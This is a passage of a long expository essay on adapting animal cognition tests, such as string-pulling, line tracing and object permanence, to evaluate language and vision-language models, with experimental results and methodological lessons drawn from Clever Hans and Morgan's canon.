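# Using Animal Cognition Tasks to Find Out What Language Models Lack

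## What animal cognition tests measure and why AI researchers borrow them

Comparative psychology, also called comparative cognition, is the experimental study of cognition across species. Its subjects, which range from chimpanzees and crows to cuttlefish and bees, cannot tell an experimenter what they understand. Researchers therefore set up situations in which an animal that understands something should act differently from one that does not, and watch what the animal does. They use "cognition" in a modest sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* follows the psychologist Sara Shettleworth in defining it as the ways animals take in, process, store and act on information from their surroundings.

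AI researchers now give versions of these tests to computer programs. Many of the early subjects were reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which learn through reward and penalty to act in an environment. More recent subjects include large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and sometimes video as well as text. Unlike a crow, an LLM can explain an idea at length, but a good explanation is weak evidence that it can use the idea, because it learned from text in which people explain things.

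### From behaviour to capacity

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on rooks, birds of the crow family, that shows how the inference works. Food lies in a transparent tube that also contains a trap. The bird can get the food out by moving a stick in one direction, but if it moves the stick in the other, the food drops into the trap and the bird can't get it back.

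A rook that learns to do this reliably may understand how the trap works, or it may have learned by association, trying various movements and repeating those that led to food until it had a habit that fits this particular tube. Both explanations predict success on the original tube, so the experimenters built more tubes with the same working parts in a different arrangement. A bird with a habit tied to the old layout should fail on the new ones, at least at first. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials, which the experimenters took as evidence of causal understanding.

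The altered tubes are a control condition, a version of a test that removes one possible explanation of the result. A claim about an animal's mind depends mostly on its controls, and one control is rarely enough. The Stanford entry cites a complaint that researchers can invent an associative explanation for any experimental outcome after the fact. In practice, a claim becomes more or less credible over a series of studies, often by rival groups.

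The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a dispute in infant research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed it up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene only. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the shape that pushed the climber down. The 2007 study's first author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference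 for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluation seldom goes through this kind of exchange.

### Means-end reasoning, object permanence and world models

Three terms come up in most of the animal tests that researchers have adapted for AI.

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action because one understands how it will achieve a goal, rather than because it earned a reward before. For example, someone whose keys have slid under the sofa might fetch a broom because its handle is long and thin enough to reach them.

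Object permanence means representing an object as still existing somewhere while it is out of sight. For example, someone who puts milk in the fridge and shuts the door still knows the milk is inside.

A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. People rely on one when they cross their own bedroom in the dark and steer around the bed. For RL agents the idea has a precise form, which Shanahan and colleagues call a transition model. It is a function that takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns the next state *s′* and the reward *r*:

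*f*(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *r*)

In some versions, the function returns probabilities over next states and rewards. An agent with this function can try out several actions internally before taking one. A "model-free" agent has only a policy, a mapping from current input to action that training has tuned. Model-free agents can perform very well, and in 2020 they accounted for many of the field's most impressive results. High performance on a task is therefore not enough to show that an agent predicts anything about its surroundings.

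Training on text alone does not rule out a world model either. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts a study in which researchers trained a language model on transcripts of a simple board game and found that its internal activations represented the state of the board. A game board is a very small world, and the result leaves open how far the same holds for strings, boxes and walls.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

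Clever Hans, a horse, is the standard example of an animal credited with too much ability. Wilhelm von Osten, a German, exhibited him in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and appeared to add, read, tell the time and name musical notes. Several eminent zoologists said they were convinced. Sceptics proposed that the horse had an extraordinary memory, or that the questioner signalled with his hat or with the hand in his carrot pocket. Others suggested smell, hypnotic influence, or "N-rays" from the human brain.

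The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with controls. His *Clever Hans* describes how he put up a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard and alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Because he mixed them, a difference between the two could not be explained by the horse being tired or distracted.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
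|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

Pfungst then tested whether Hans relied on visual signs. He fitted the horse with large blinders and asked questions from beside him, sometimes in view and sometimes not. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both, so discomfort did not explain the difference. An earlier round had been much less clear because its smaller blinders did not reliably block Hans's view. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had peeked, and he got 72% of those right.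 Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight, which wrongly suggested that Hans did not need visual signs.

The signals were tiny movements that questioners made without knowing it. They bent forward slightly after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when it reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose, which let him get any answer he liked from the horse.

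Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that researchers were still forgetting the lesson. He cited a study of scent-detection dogs in which handlers reported more alerts at sites they wrongly believed held a target scent. He proposed that nobody who knows the right answer should both ask the question and score the response.

In 1894, before the Hans affair, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a more general safeguard. It became known as Morgan's canon, which says that researchers should not attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if they can attribute it to one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan's own dog opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen the trick begin with an accidental lift that let the dog out, but a visitor might have thought the dog understood latches.

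Morgan's canon has drawn much criticism. The entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it is now mainly read as a rule of parsimony, under which the simpler explanation should win. But "simpler" can mean several things. An explanation with fewer mental processes may require more evolutionary changes, for example if it assumes that chimpanzees lack a capacity that humans, their close relatives, have. Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A narrower version of the canon holds up better. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before they infer a more complex process. With an LLM, they would first rule out what such models are known to do well, which includes reproducing and recombining text from training.

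### Crediting too little, and competence against performance

Researchers have also often made the opposite mistake of refusing to credit an animal with a human-like capacity that it has. The primatologist Frans de Waal named this "anthropodenial." Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools because they ignored tools that experimenters laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are good for swinging but poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed the mirror test for self-recognition because the mirrors were too small.

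These cases illustrate the difference between competence, what a system can do in principle, and performance, what it does in a given test. The distinction also applies to language models. Mitchell cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank on fairly small models. The probabilities these models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when the researchers asked them outright for a judgement. The question made demands unrelated to grammar.

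An appeal to competence can also become an excuse, because someone can call the test unsuitable whenever a subject fails. The Stanford entry notes that researchers on chimpanzee mindreading have repeatedly explained away negative results this way. They were sometimes right. The gibbon case is persuasive because the experimenters removed the supposed obstacle and the behaviour appeared. Without that step, the claim that a test was unfair is an untested hypothesis.

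### How a language model becomes a test subject

An animal in an experiment has a body, is surrounded by objects, and wants food, none of which is true of an ordinary computer program. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that nobody could put a digital assistant such as Siri in a maze. They saw RL agents in simulated 3D worlds as the way around this. These agents receive a camera view, move around, and get reward by touching green spheres that stand in for food.

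To give a language model an animal cognition test, the researcher writes a program that turns the scene into something the model accepts, such as a paragraph of text, a grid of characters, an image or a video clip. The model returns text, which the program reads as an answer ("the left string") or an action ("move forward"). The program then updates the scene and sends the next description. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, usually stay fixed throughout the test, so its only memory of the experiment is what stays in the prompt. If the program drops early turns to save space, the model has no access to them.

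Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, used this method to give OpenAI's GPT-4o a reasoning test that animal researchers have run on many species. An opening message explained how the task worked. Each later message offered a choice between two words, and the message after the model's reply marked the choice correct or incorrect. After 60 such trials, the model was given pairs it had not seen before. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of rodent experiments for language models, provides much less information, with the same uninformative instructions for every task and only a reward number as feedback.

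Those choices belong to the interface, which is everything between a model and the task, including how the scene is shown, which actions are allowed, how much history is kept, and the prompt. An interface artifact is a success or failure caused by the interface rather than the capacity under test. Unlike animals, models also come with settings chosen by their developers. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), developers' decisions about safety tuning, tools and system instructions can substantially change how a model appears in a psychological test.

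The format of a puzzle can greatly affect how well a model does. Mitchell's group used puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule by which coloured grids change, given a few examples. Researchers usually give these to models as text, with a digit for each colour, because the models tested up to 2025 did far worse with pictures. Accuracy scores alone would have hidden two other problems. When given digits, Google's Gemini model stated a rule about their numerical properties, which someone looking at colours could not have come up with. When given images, models sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the dimensions of the grid.

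The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model solves a problem. According to the Asterisk essay, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often failed mathematical word problems until users added "Let's think step by step". The phrase led it to write out intermediate steps, which became part of the prompt for it to use. The essay compares this to hanging the tool from a branch for the gibbon.

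### The case for borrowing the methods

Shanahan and colleagues made an early case for using animal cognition tests in AI research. They argued that common sense rests on a grasp of objects, space and causality, and that many animals have this to some degree without language. To understand "the falling rock smashed the bottle", a listener needs to know what an object is, what motion is, and how one event causes another. Animal researchers already had non-verbal tests of this knowledge, which AI researchers could use to evaluate agents and design their training. They also suggested that systems trained on text alone might never match humans at common sense. That prediction does not cover the many later models also trained on images and video.

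Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, extend the argument to AI systems in general, including language models. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, which holds that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. If the thesis holds, whether an AI system has a given capacity is an empirical question, and researchers can credit the system with too much or too little. Their example of crediting too much is image recognition. Neural networks can match or beat people at naming objects in photographs, yet their accuracy may collapse after changes to the image that no human would notice, which suggests that they rely on surface features such as texture.

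A test can also credit its subject with too little ability. Dogs failed a hidden-object test because the moving container distracted them, and LLMs doing arithmetic are a similar case. Software first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, so an LLM does not receive a number digit by digit. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a longer one is split at awkward places. Forcing the software to cut numbers from right to left, so that the chunks line up as they do in column addition, greatly improves the results, which shows that the weakness was at least partly in how the model received the numbers.

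Rane and colleagues turn the same outlook into five working principles.

They begin with adversarial controls, meaning that experimenters should try to disprove their own favourite explanation. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules of the form "when this appears, choose that" instead of learning to match.

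Next, the stimuli should vary. A monkey that seems to count dots may be comparing the total amount of black. If the experimenter holds the black area constant, the monkey can use the size of each dot instead. Brannon and Terrace needed seven sets of images to rule out such shortcuts in macaques. The number of stimuli can matter too. Pigeons in a matching task memorised the answers with 24 stimuli and switched to a general rule with hundreds.

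The third principle is to study errors. Rane and colleagues would replace the question "Can this model reason logically?" with questions about which situations it reasons logically in and what those situations have in common. Comparative psychologists have also been moving toward studying errors. The Stanford entry describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and others to look for "signatures", the whole pattern of mistakes, limits and biases that a given mental process should produce. These patterns help distinguish between processes because fewer processes will produce the same set of wrong answers than the same correct answer.

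Researchers also need to name a behaviour separately from the mechanism that produces it. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do this less as the pups grow. Biologists call the behaviour "functional" teaching because it looks like teaching, but nobody has shown that the adults represent what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues suggest also using the label "functional" when a language model passes tests of reasoning about other minds.

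Their last principle is to meet the subject where it is, which means testing the hypothesis rigorously without making the task needlessly hard for the animal. For LLMs, this can mean writing prompts carefully. Rane and colleagues add that physical reasoning problems may hide abilities that LLMs show elsewhere, because LLMs have no direct experience of the physical world. That advice is sensible for someone studying logic but of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model can handle the physical world, because that person needs to measure physical reasoning itself.

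Rane and colleagues expect some methods from animal cognition to work on LLMs, because those methods have already had to work on animals as different as wasps, pigeons and apes. This is their reply to the objection that tests for wordless animals may have nothing to teach about LLMs, which consume enormous amounts of data and computing power and depend entirely on language. They concede that the results may be less interesting than they hope. They also see an advantage in tests that use few words. A model asked about a logical principle will usually define it persuasively, and a task that does not depend on the definition can show whether the model understands the principle.

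The reply is more convincing about methods than about particular tasks. Controls and error analysis assume very little about the subject, but a specific animal test is designed to rule out rival explanations of animal behavior. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner calls comparisons between natural and artificial intelligence "fraught" even as they grow more ambitious. The trap-tube controls guard against habits that a rook might pick up during the experiment, but a language model's training data may include the published description of the trap-tube and its solution. Mitchell lists this kind of contamination among the main reasons that AI test scores mislead, together with "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions it met in training. Anyone who gives an animal test to a language model therefore has to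 work out again which rival explanations to rule out.

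## String-pulling and following a line to its end

In a string-pulling test, food is tied to a string and placed out of an animal's reach, so the animal can get it only by pulling the string. Jacobs and Osvath (2015), in *The String-Pulling Paradigm in Comparative Psychology*, counted over 200 studies of more than 160 species of birds and mammals. The test seems like a good way to study means-end reasoning because string itself is no use to a hungry bird. A bird that pulls it without training may have worked out that the string will bring the food.

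The bird may also just like tugging at things. With only one string, an animal that pulls it for any reason gets fed. Researchers therefore use a patterned-string task, in which they lay out several strings, attach only one to the reward, and record which string the animal pulls.

### What the proximity rule can and cannot solve

Suppose an animal doesn't understand that a string must be connected to food to pull it in, and always pulls the string end nearest the food. Two strings lie on a tray, with their near ends at the 0 cm and 10 cm marks on the front edge. The food is at the back edge, 30 cm away.

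| Layout | Path of the string tied to the food | Near end closest to the food | Result of following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Straight back | Its own | Correct |
| Slanted to the right, food on the left string | From 0 cm at the front to 10 cm at the back | The other string's | Wrong |
| Slanted to the right, food on the right string | From 10 cm at the front to 20 cm at the back | Its own | Correct |
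| Crossed | From 0 cm at the front to 10 cm at the back, or the reverse | The other string's | Wrong |
| Broken (parallel strings, food behind both, a gap in one) | Straight back | Both equally close | A guess |

If the experimenter varies which string has the food, an animal using the rule will score 100% on parallel strings, about 50% on slanted and broken ones, and 0% on crossed ones. An animal that understands connection should do well on all four. Crossed strings are the most useful layout because the rule and understanding lead to opposite choices. A score near zero there is good evidence that the animal is using the rule, while a score near 50% suggests guessing or a preference for one side.

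Experimenters need to mix the layouts, though, because no single one is enough. An animal that gets many crossed trials can learn to pull the end farther from the food. Broken strings remove distance as a clue, but an animal could solve them by learning to avoid gaps.

### How crows and bumblebees do it

New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, often pull up food on a hanging string at the first attempt. One explanation is insight, meaning that the bird imagines the result before it acts. Another is perceptual feedback, meaning that seeing the food come closer with each pull rewards the bird and keeps it pulling.

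In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor and colleagues (2010) tested whether the birds plan the whole sequence of pulls in advance or rely on seeing the food move. They restricted the crows' view of the food as it rose. Experienced string-pullers became less efficient and made more errors, while inexperienced crows either failed or succeeded by trial and error. When a mirror beside the apparatus let the birds watch the food move, two inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced group. A bird that had planned the whole sequence in advance should have depended much less on the view.

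In a follow-up study, *An End to Insight?*, Taylor, Knaebe and Gray (2012) coiled the strings on a flat surface, so the first pulls took up slack without moving the food. No crow showed a significant preference for the connected string, and only one ever got the food, although people given the same problem solved it.

Bumblebees can learn to pull strings too. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling…*, Alem and colleagues (2016) put artificial flowers holding sugar water under a transparent sheet, with an attached string sticking out. Only 2 of 110 untrained bees worked out how to get the flower. With step-by-step training, 23 of 40 learned, and about 60% of bees that had watched a trained bee succeeded.

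*Does Bumblebee Preference of Continuous Over Interrupted Strings in String-Pulling Tasks Indicate Means-End Comprehension?* (Wen et al., 2024) then examined what trained bees had learned. The bees preferred a connected string to one with a gap, even when the strings were a new colour. But the preference weakened if the experimenters had hidden the join between string and flower during training, and it disappeared when the connected string was coiled. The researchers concluded that the bees were matching the scene to a remembered picture of a string running to a flower, rather than understanding the connection.

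### Line tracing as the closest test for a model

No preprint appears to report a string-pulling test of a language model. The nearest counterpart is line tracing, in which a VLM is shown a picture of one or more lines and must report where a line goes. This tests whether the model can perceive that two things are connected, but not the choice to pull, because the question includes the information that the connection matters, which a crow is not given.

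A perfect score at line tracing would not demonstrate means-end reasoning. But a poor score would suggest that a model will struggle with string-pulling tasks shown as pictures, because a model that cannot tell which string reaches the food will often pick the wrong one, even if it can explain well why pulling works.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) used circuit diagrams in which wires ran from numbered ports on a central board to between 4 and 10 components. The task was to say which component a given port was connected to, and guessing would succeed about 14% of the time. The wires crossed, and the prompt explained that a wire never turns at a crossing. One human evaluator scored 99.5% on the standard version, in which each wire had one of five colours.

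The experimenters also varied the colours of the wires, which works much like changing the layout of strings. When every wire had its own colour, a model could match the colour at the port to the colour at the component without following the wire between them. Making all the wires the same colour removed this shortcut. Nearly every model did better when the colours were unique, and the best score on same-coloured wires was 27%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

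Distance also affected accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on same-coloured wires, each extra 100 pixels between port and component multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.43, and each extra crossing multiplied them by about 0.59. Both effects fit a model that traces the wire but sometimes makes mistakes, since a longer wire with more crossings gives it more chances to go wrong. But most models also did worse at longer distances when the colours were unique and no tracing was needed. That looks more like the proximity rule, with models favouring components near the port. Berman and Deng concluded that most of the models could not trace lines, but they could not tell whether the three strongest were tracing inaccurately or using better shortcuts.

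Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, came closer to the layout of a patterned-string task. They drew tangled strings, named one end and asked for the other. Each puzzle had two versions with identical geometry, one with all the strings the same colour and one with a different colour for each. They proposed measuring a model's reliance on colour as the difference between its two scores:

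Δ = accuracy with distinct colours − accuracy with one colour

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the strings more reliably when their colours differed, and had trouble with even two interleaved strings of the same colour. These initial observations have no accuracy figures, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the circuit results on a newer model.

### Wires that never cross

Crossings make a picture ambiguous, so a model might fail on tangled wires and still be able to follow a plain line. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. They adapted the circuit diagrams so that all the wires were the same colour and none touched or overlapped, and they placed coloured dots along each wire. The model had to list the dots in order and then name the component at the end, so it could not score by guessing the component alone.

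The test had 354 wires in 50 images, and each model did the full set three times. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the wires completely right, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 51.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5%. The experimenters ran these models without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Between 40% and 54% of each model's errors were jumps to a nearby wire. The model began on the correct wire, switched to a neighbour, and either followed the neighbour for at least two dots or named the component at its end. A different fault accounted for about another fifth to two fifths of errors, depending on the model. In these, the model went wrong at the first dot and never got onto the correct wire.

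A second test used a single line wound into a spiral, so the only line near any turn was another turn of the same line. The researchers kept its length fixed and varied the number of turns, from 1.4–1.8 in the loosest spirals to 2.2–2.7 in the tightest. Eight dots of different colours lay along each spiral. Ten people also did the task, with a limit of 20 seconds per image.

| | Loose spirals | Medium spirals | Dense spirals |
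|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Eight colours can come in 40,320 different orders, so even GPT-5.4's 20.3% is far above chance. A single misplaced dot makes the whole answer wrong, but GPT-5.4 got the first four dots right on 48% of dense spirals. Results on the loose spirals show that most of these models understood the instructions, could name the colours and could answer in the required form, so problems with these don't explain their failure on the dense spirals.

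On dense spirals, GPT-5.4 typically erred by jumping outwards to a dot in the same direction on the next turn of the spiral. Gemini 3 Flash rarely did this, and most of its errors fitted no category. When a model got the same image wrong in two runs, it gave exactly the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model, so the errors were not random.

Low image resolution could explain the errors, since a blurred image might merge neighbouring turns. Hong and colleagues tested this by doubling the width and height of the dense images. GPT-5.4 rose from 20.3% to 22.0%, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 48.3% to 47.0%, and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 8.7% to 16.0%. Low resolution, one kind of interface artifact, is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

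### What happens at a crossing

*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) put the crossings back and controlled how many there were. Each of its 6,192 basic images showed a single path of straight segments with a coloured shape at every corner, and the model had to list all the shapes in order. The paths also varied in how winding they were and how many corners they had. A second set of images added short grey lines near the path as distractions.

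Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.3% of the basic paths completely right, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Crossings reduced accuracy more than any other factor. On paths that crossed themselves, GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence up to the first crossing right 96.6% of the time, but its accuracy dropped sharply at the crossing. The grey lines caused a smaller loss of accuracy that built up along the path.

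GPT-5.4 did better here than on wires that never crossed, probably because the program that drew these paths kept separate stretches of line apart except where they crossed. The circuit wires and spirals had neighbouring stretches of line running alongside them. The prompt also helped more here, specifying exactly how many shapes to list and which colours and shapes were possible. Models did worse when the experimenters left out the number. A single score for "line tracing" would hide these differences.

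One model also clearly failed for reasons other than perception. On 480 of the harder paths, GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that reasons at length, got 57.5% right, against 47.3% for ordinary GPT-5.4. The Pro version failed mostly by not answering. It gave a final answer on only 60.4% of these paths, and 95.2% of those answers were right. Petrova and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the model running out of its reasoning budget. It may have finished mostly the easier paths, so 95.2% probably overestimates how accurate it would be with a larger budget.

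### Where the next dot fades

In a VLM, a vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The language model then processes those numbers together with the text of the question. A tracing error could arise at either stage.

Hong and colleagues looked for the source with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to see whether they contain a given piece of information. This requires access to the activations, so they used open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. Each picture showed a straight line with four coloured dots on it, either alone, with one parallel line beside it, or with a parallel line on each side.

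They trained two probes on the activations at each dot's position, one to predict that dot's colour and the other to predict the colour of the next dot along the line. The second probe can succeed only if the activations contain some information about where the line goes.

| | Line alone | One neighbour | Two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model traces the line correctly | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Probe reads the current dot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
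| Probe reads the next dot | 57.0% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

The probe figures come from the vision encoder layer where the second probe did best. Chance accuracy for the next dot is about 14%. The current dot could still be decoded perfectly as accuracy for the next dot fell, and this decline was already present before the language model received the image. A second open model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed a similar pattern, with tracing accuracy falling from 99% to 87% and then 33%.

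This suggests that the encoder loses information about which dots are connected, but the probe results are not conclusive. With no neighbours, the model traced every line correctly, even though the probe could read the next dot only 57% of the time. The model must have got the rest of the information from elsewhere, perhaps by combining several patches, so a weak reading at one position does not prove that the information is gone from the model.

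One control condition supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept the neighbouring dots but removed the lines joining them, the probe's score for the next dot fell to 46.6%, yet the model still traced 99.3% of the lines correctly. So some of the fading comes from having more coloured dots nearby and doesn't impair tracing. Tracing collapsed only when the extra dots formed lines that the model could follow by mistake.

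In another experiment, the neighbouring lines shared some of the target line's colours, in the same order, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.5% right. Accuracy rose to 90.0% when the experimenters masked the competing dot on a neighbouring line, but did not change when they masked a random empty patch. This is better evidence than the probes that similar neighbours cause the errors, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and errors fell.

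The team also measured attention, the weight a model gives to one part of its input when it processes another. They compared the weight from the second dot to the correct third dot with the average weight from the second dot to its counterparts on the two neighbouring lines:

Δ = *a*(2 → 3) − ½ [*a*(2 → neighbour 1) + *a*(2 → neighbour 2)]

A positive value means the encoder favours the correct continuation. The value was lowest, and the model made the most errors, when the neighbours most resembled the target line.

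This evidence doesn't establish where errors arise inside GPT-5.4, Gemini or Claude, because their activations are not public. Those models make similar errors, but the causes may differ.

### Size, instructions and reasoning

Larger models helped only a little. Hong and colleagues compared vision encoders of 302 and 411 million parameters in the Qwen3-VL family, and of 151 and 545 million in Google's Gemma 4. The probe for the next dot did about equally well on the smaller and larger encoders. These size ranges are narrow, so the results don't show how a much larger encoder would do. A comparison of whole Qwen3-VL models covered a far wider range, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gains from size were modest there too, and they shrank as the spirals got denser.

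Instructions did not help much either. In one condition, the prompt included the human procedure, which was to start at the marked point, move only to a dot joined to it by a visible line, and ignore dots that were merely close. In another, each model wrote its own tracing procedure, which was then added to its prompt. These procedures were sensible and resembled the human one. GPT-5.4 got 72.5% of dense spirals right with the ordinary prompt, 71.0% with the human procedure, and between 51.0% and 75.0% with its own. Evidently, a model can describe how to trace a line without being able to do it reliably, and tests that use few words are meant to expose this gap.

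GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% in the prompt experiment, far above its earlier 20.3%, because the researchers had turned on extended reasoning. In a direct comparison, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on dense spirals by 55.5 percentage points. Most other models gained much less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero.

To achieve this gain, GPT-5.4 used about 500 tokens of reasoning on a loose spiral and over 3,400 on a dense one. In its written reasoning on loose spirals, the model described moving from one dot to the next. On dense ones, it sorted the dots into inner and outer rings or estimated their angles and distances from the centre, then worked out the order in which a spiral would connect them.

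Hong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models lack a stable way to trace, and call the benefits of reasoning uneven. That is fair as a description of tracing, but a correct answer reached by geometry is enough for someone who only wants to know which dots are connected. However, the geometric method depends on the line being a regular spiral. A tangled cable has no centre to measure from, so success on spirals may not carry over.

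The team's metro map test gives some idea of how models handle less regular lines. Models had to list the stations along a line of a given colour, with reasoning turned on. Gemini 3 Flash got 30 of 50 right, GPT-5.4 got 29, Kimi K3 got 28 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 16. Every model produced longer reasoning for its wrong answers than for its correct ones, probably because it wrote more when a map was confusing.

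### Tools that redraw the picture

People often trace the line in a hard maze or tangled diagram with a finger or pen. Hong and colleagues describe no tools for cropping an image or running code, so the models in their results had to answer from the picture as given. A model that can enlarge part of an image or count pixels might do better.

*Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) let models write Python code to crop or overlay images and ask an image generator to redraw them. One of its six tasks showed four numbers and four letters, with a dashed line joining each number to a letter. The model could, for example, have the dashed lines redrawn as solid ones, then look at the new picture and continue. This setup improved path tracing by up to 24%. An older toolbox with fixed functions, such as detecting objects and estimating depth, often did not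 help on this kind of task and sometimes made results worse.

The researchers had written examples showing the models which kind of redrawing to try, so some of the benefit might have come from the examples. To check, they removed only the image generator, and performance fell on all six tasks. In another experiment, an automatic search found useful strategies without human examples and recovered most of the gains.

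This resembles hanging the tool where the gibbon can reach it, except that the image generator does part of the tracing itself, because it has to join the right dashes to turn a dashed line into a solid one. The result shows that the combined system can follow lines better than the VLM alone, but not that the VLM had the ability all along and lacked a way to express it.

### Real cables and a robot that moves them

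*TRACE* (Shivakumar, Ransing and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with a robot system built for tracing cables. Two to four identical white USB cables, each 1.8 metres long, lay tangled on a table between two hubs. The robot system traces each cable from both ends. If the two traces differ, the robot pushes the cables apart and takes another picture.

The experimenters gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Nano Banana Pro, Google's image-generation model, photographs of 20 scenes of tangled cables and asked each model to recolour every cable a different colour. They measured the share of total cable length coloured correctly before and after the robot moved the cables.

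| | Before the robot moved the cables | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| Robot system | 40.2% | 89.3% |

The first column is weak evidence against the general models. The specialist system did hardly better than Nano Banana Pro, which suggests that the photographs were too ambiguous. The second column is stronger evidence, because the specialist could now trace most of the cable and the results of the other two had barely changed. Part of that gap may still come from the answer format. The models had to answer by producing an edited photograph, and an answer with an invented cable scored zero, so a model could match the plugs to the right cables and still score zero because it drew them badly.

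The robot improved its score by acting on the cables and looking again, much as a crow does better when it can watch the food rise. Most tracing tests give a model one fixed picture, so it can't do this, but *Paint What You See* (2026) lets models draw on a canvas stroke by stroke, look at the result and undo mistakes. One task was to draw a path through a maze, which requires finding a route as well as following it. GPT-5.5 drew a perfect path through the simple maze after 25 undos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 18% of the way. No model solved the harder maze. None of these studies covers models released in the autumn of 2026, and GPT-5.5 is among the newest they test.

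## Object permanence and keeping track of hidden things

In a patterned-string task, the animal can see everything it needs. Many problems are harder because something important is out of sight, like milk in a closed fridge. Psychologists mainly test for object permanence by hiding something and watching where the subject searches, or by staging an event that would be impossible if hidden objects continued to exist and checking for signs of surprise.

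### Search tasks

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of object permanence in infants into six stages. Infants in the first two stages do not search for a fully hidden object, and those in the third can retrieve a partly hidden one, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*. The last three stages correspond to increasingly difficult search tests. The ages below come from *Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys.

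| Test | What the experimenter does | Age at which infants pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single visible displacement | Hides a toy in one place while the infant watches | 8–12 months |
| Successive visible displacement | Moves the toy between several hiding places while the infant watches | 12–18 months |
| Invisible displacement | Puts the toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there and shows that the container is empty | 18–24 months |

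When infants who have only just begun to search for hidden objects see a toy in one location and then watch someone hide it in another, they look for it in the first location. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

Invisible displacement is the hardest test because the infant never sees the toy in its final position. The infant sees a container go behind a screen with the toy inside and come out empty, and must infer that the toy is behind the screen. Some animals pass only visible displacement, as the title of *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* indicates. Hornbills can also pass invisible displacement, according to *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*.

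### Violation of expectation

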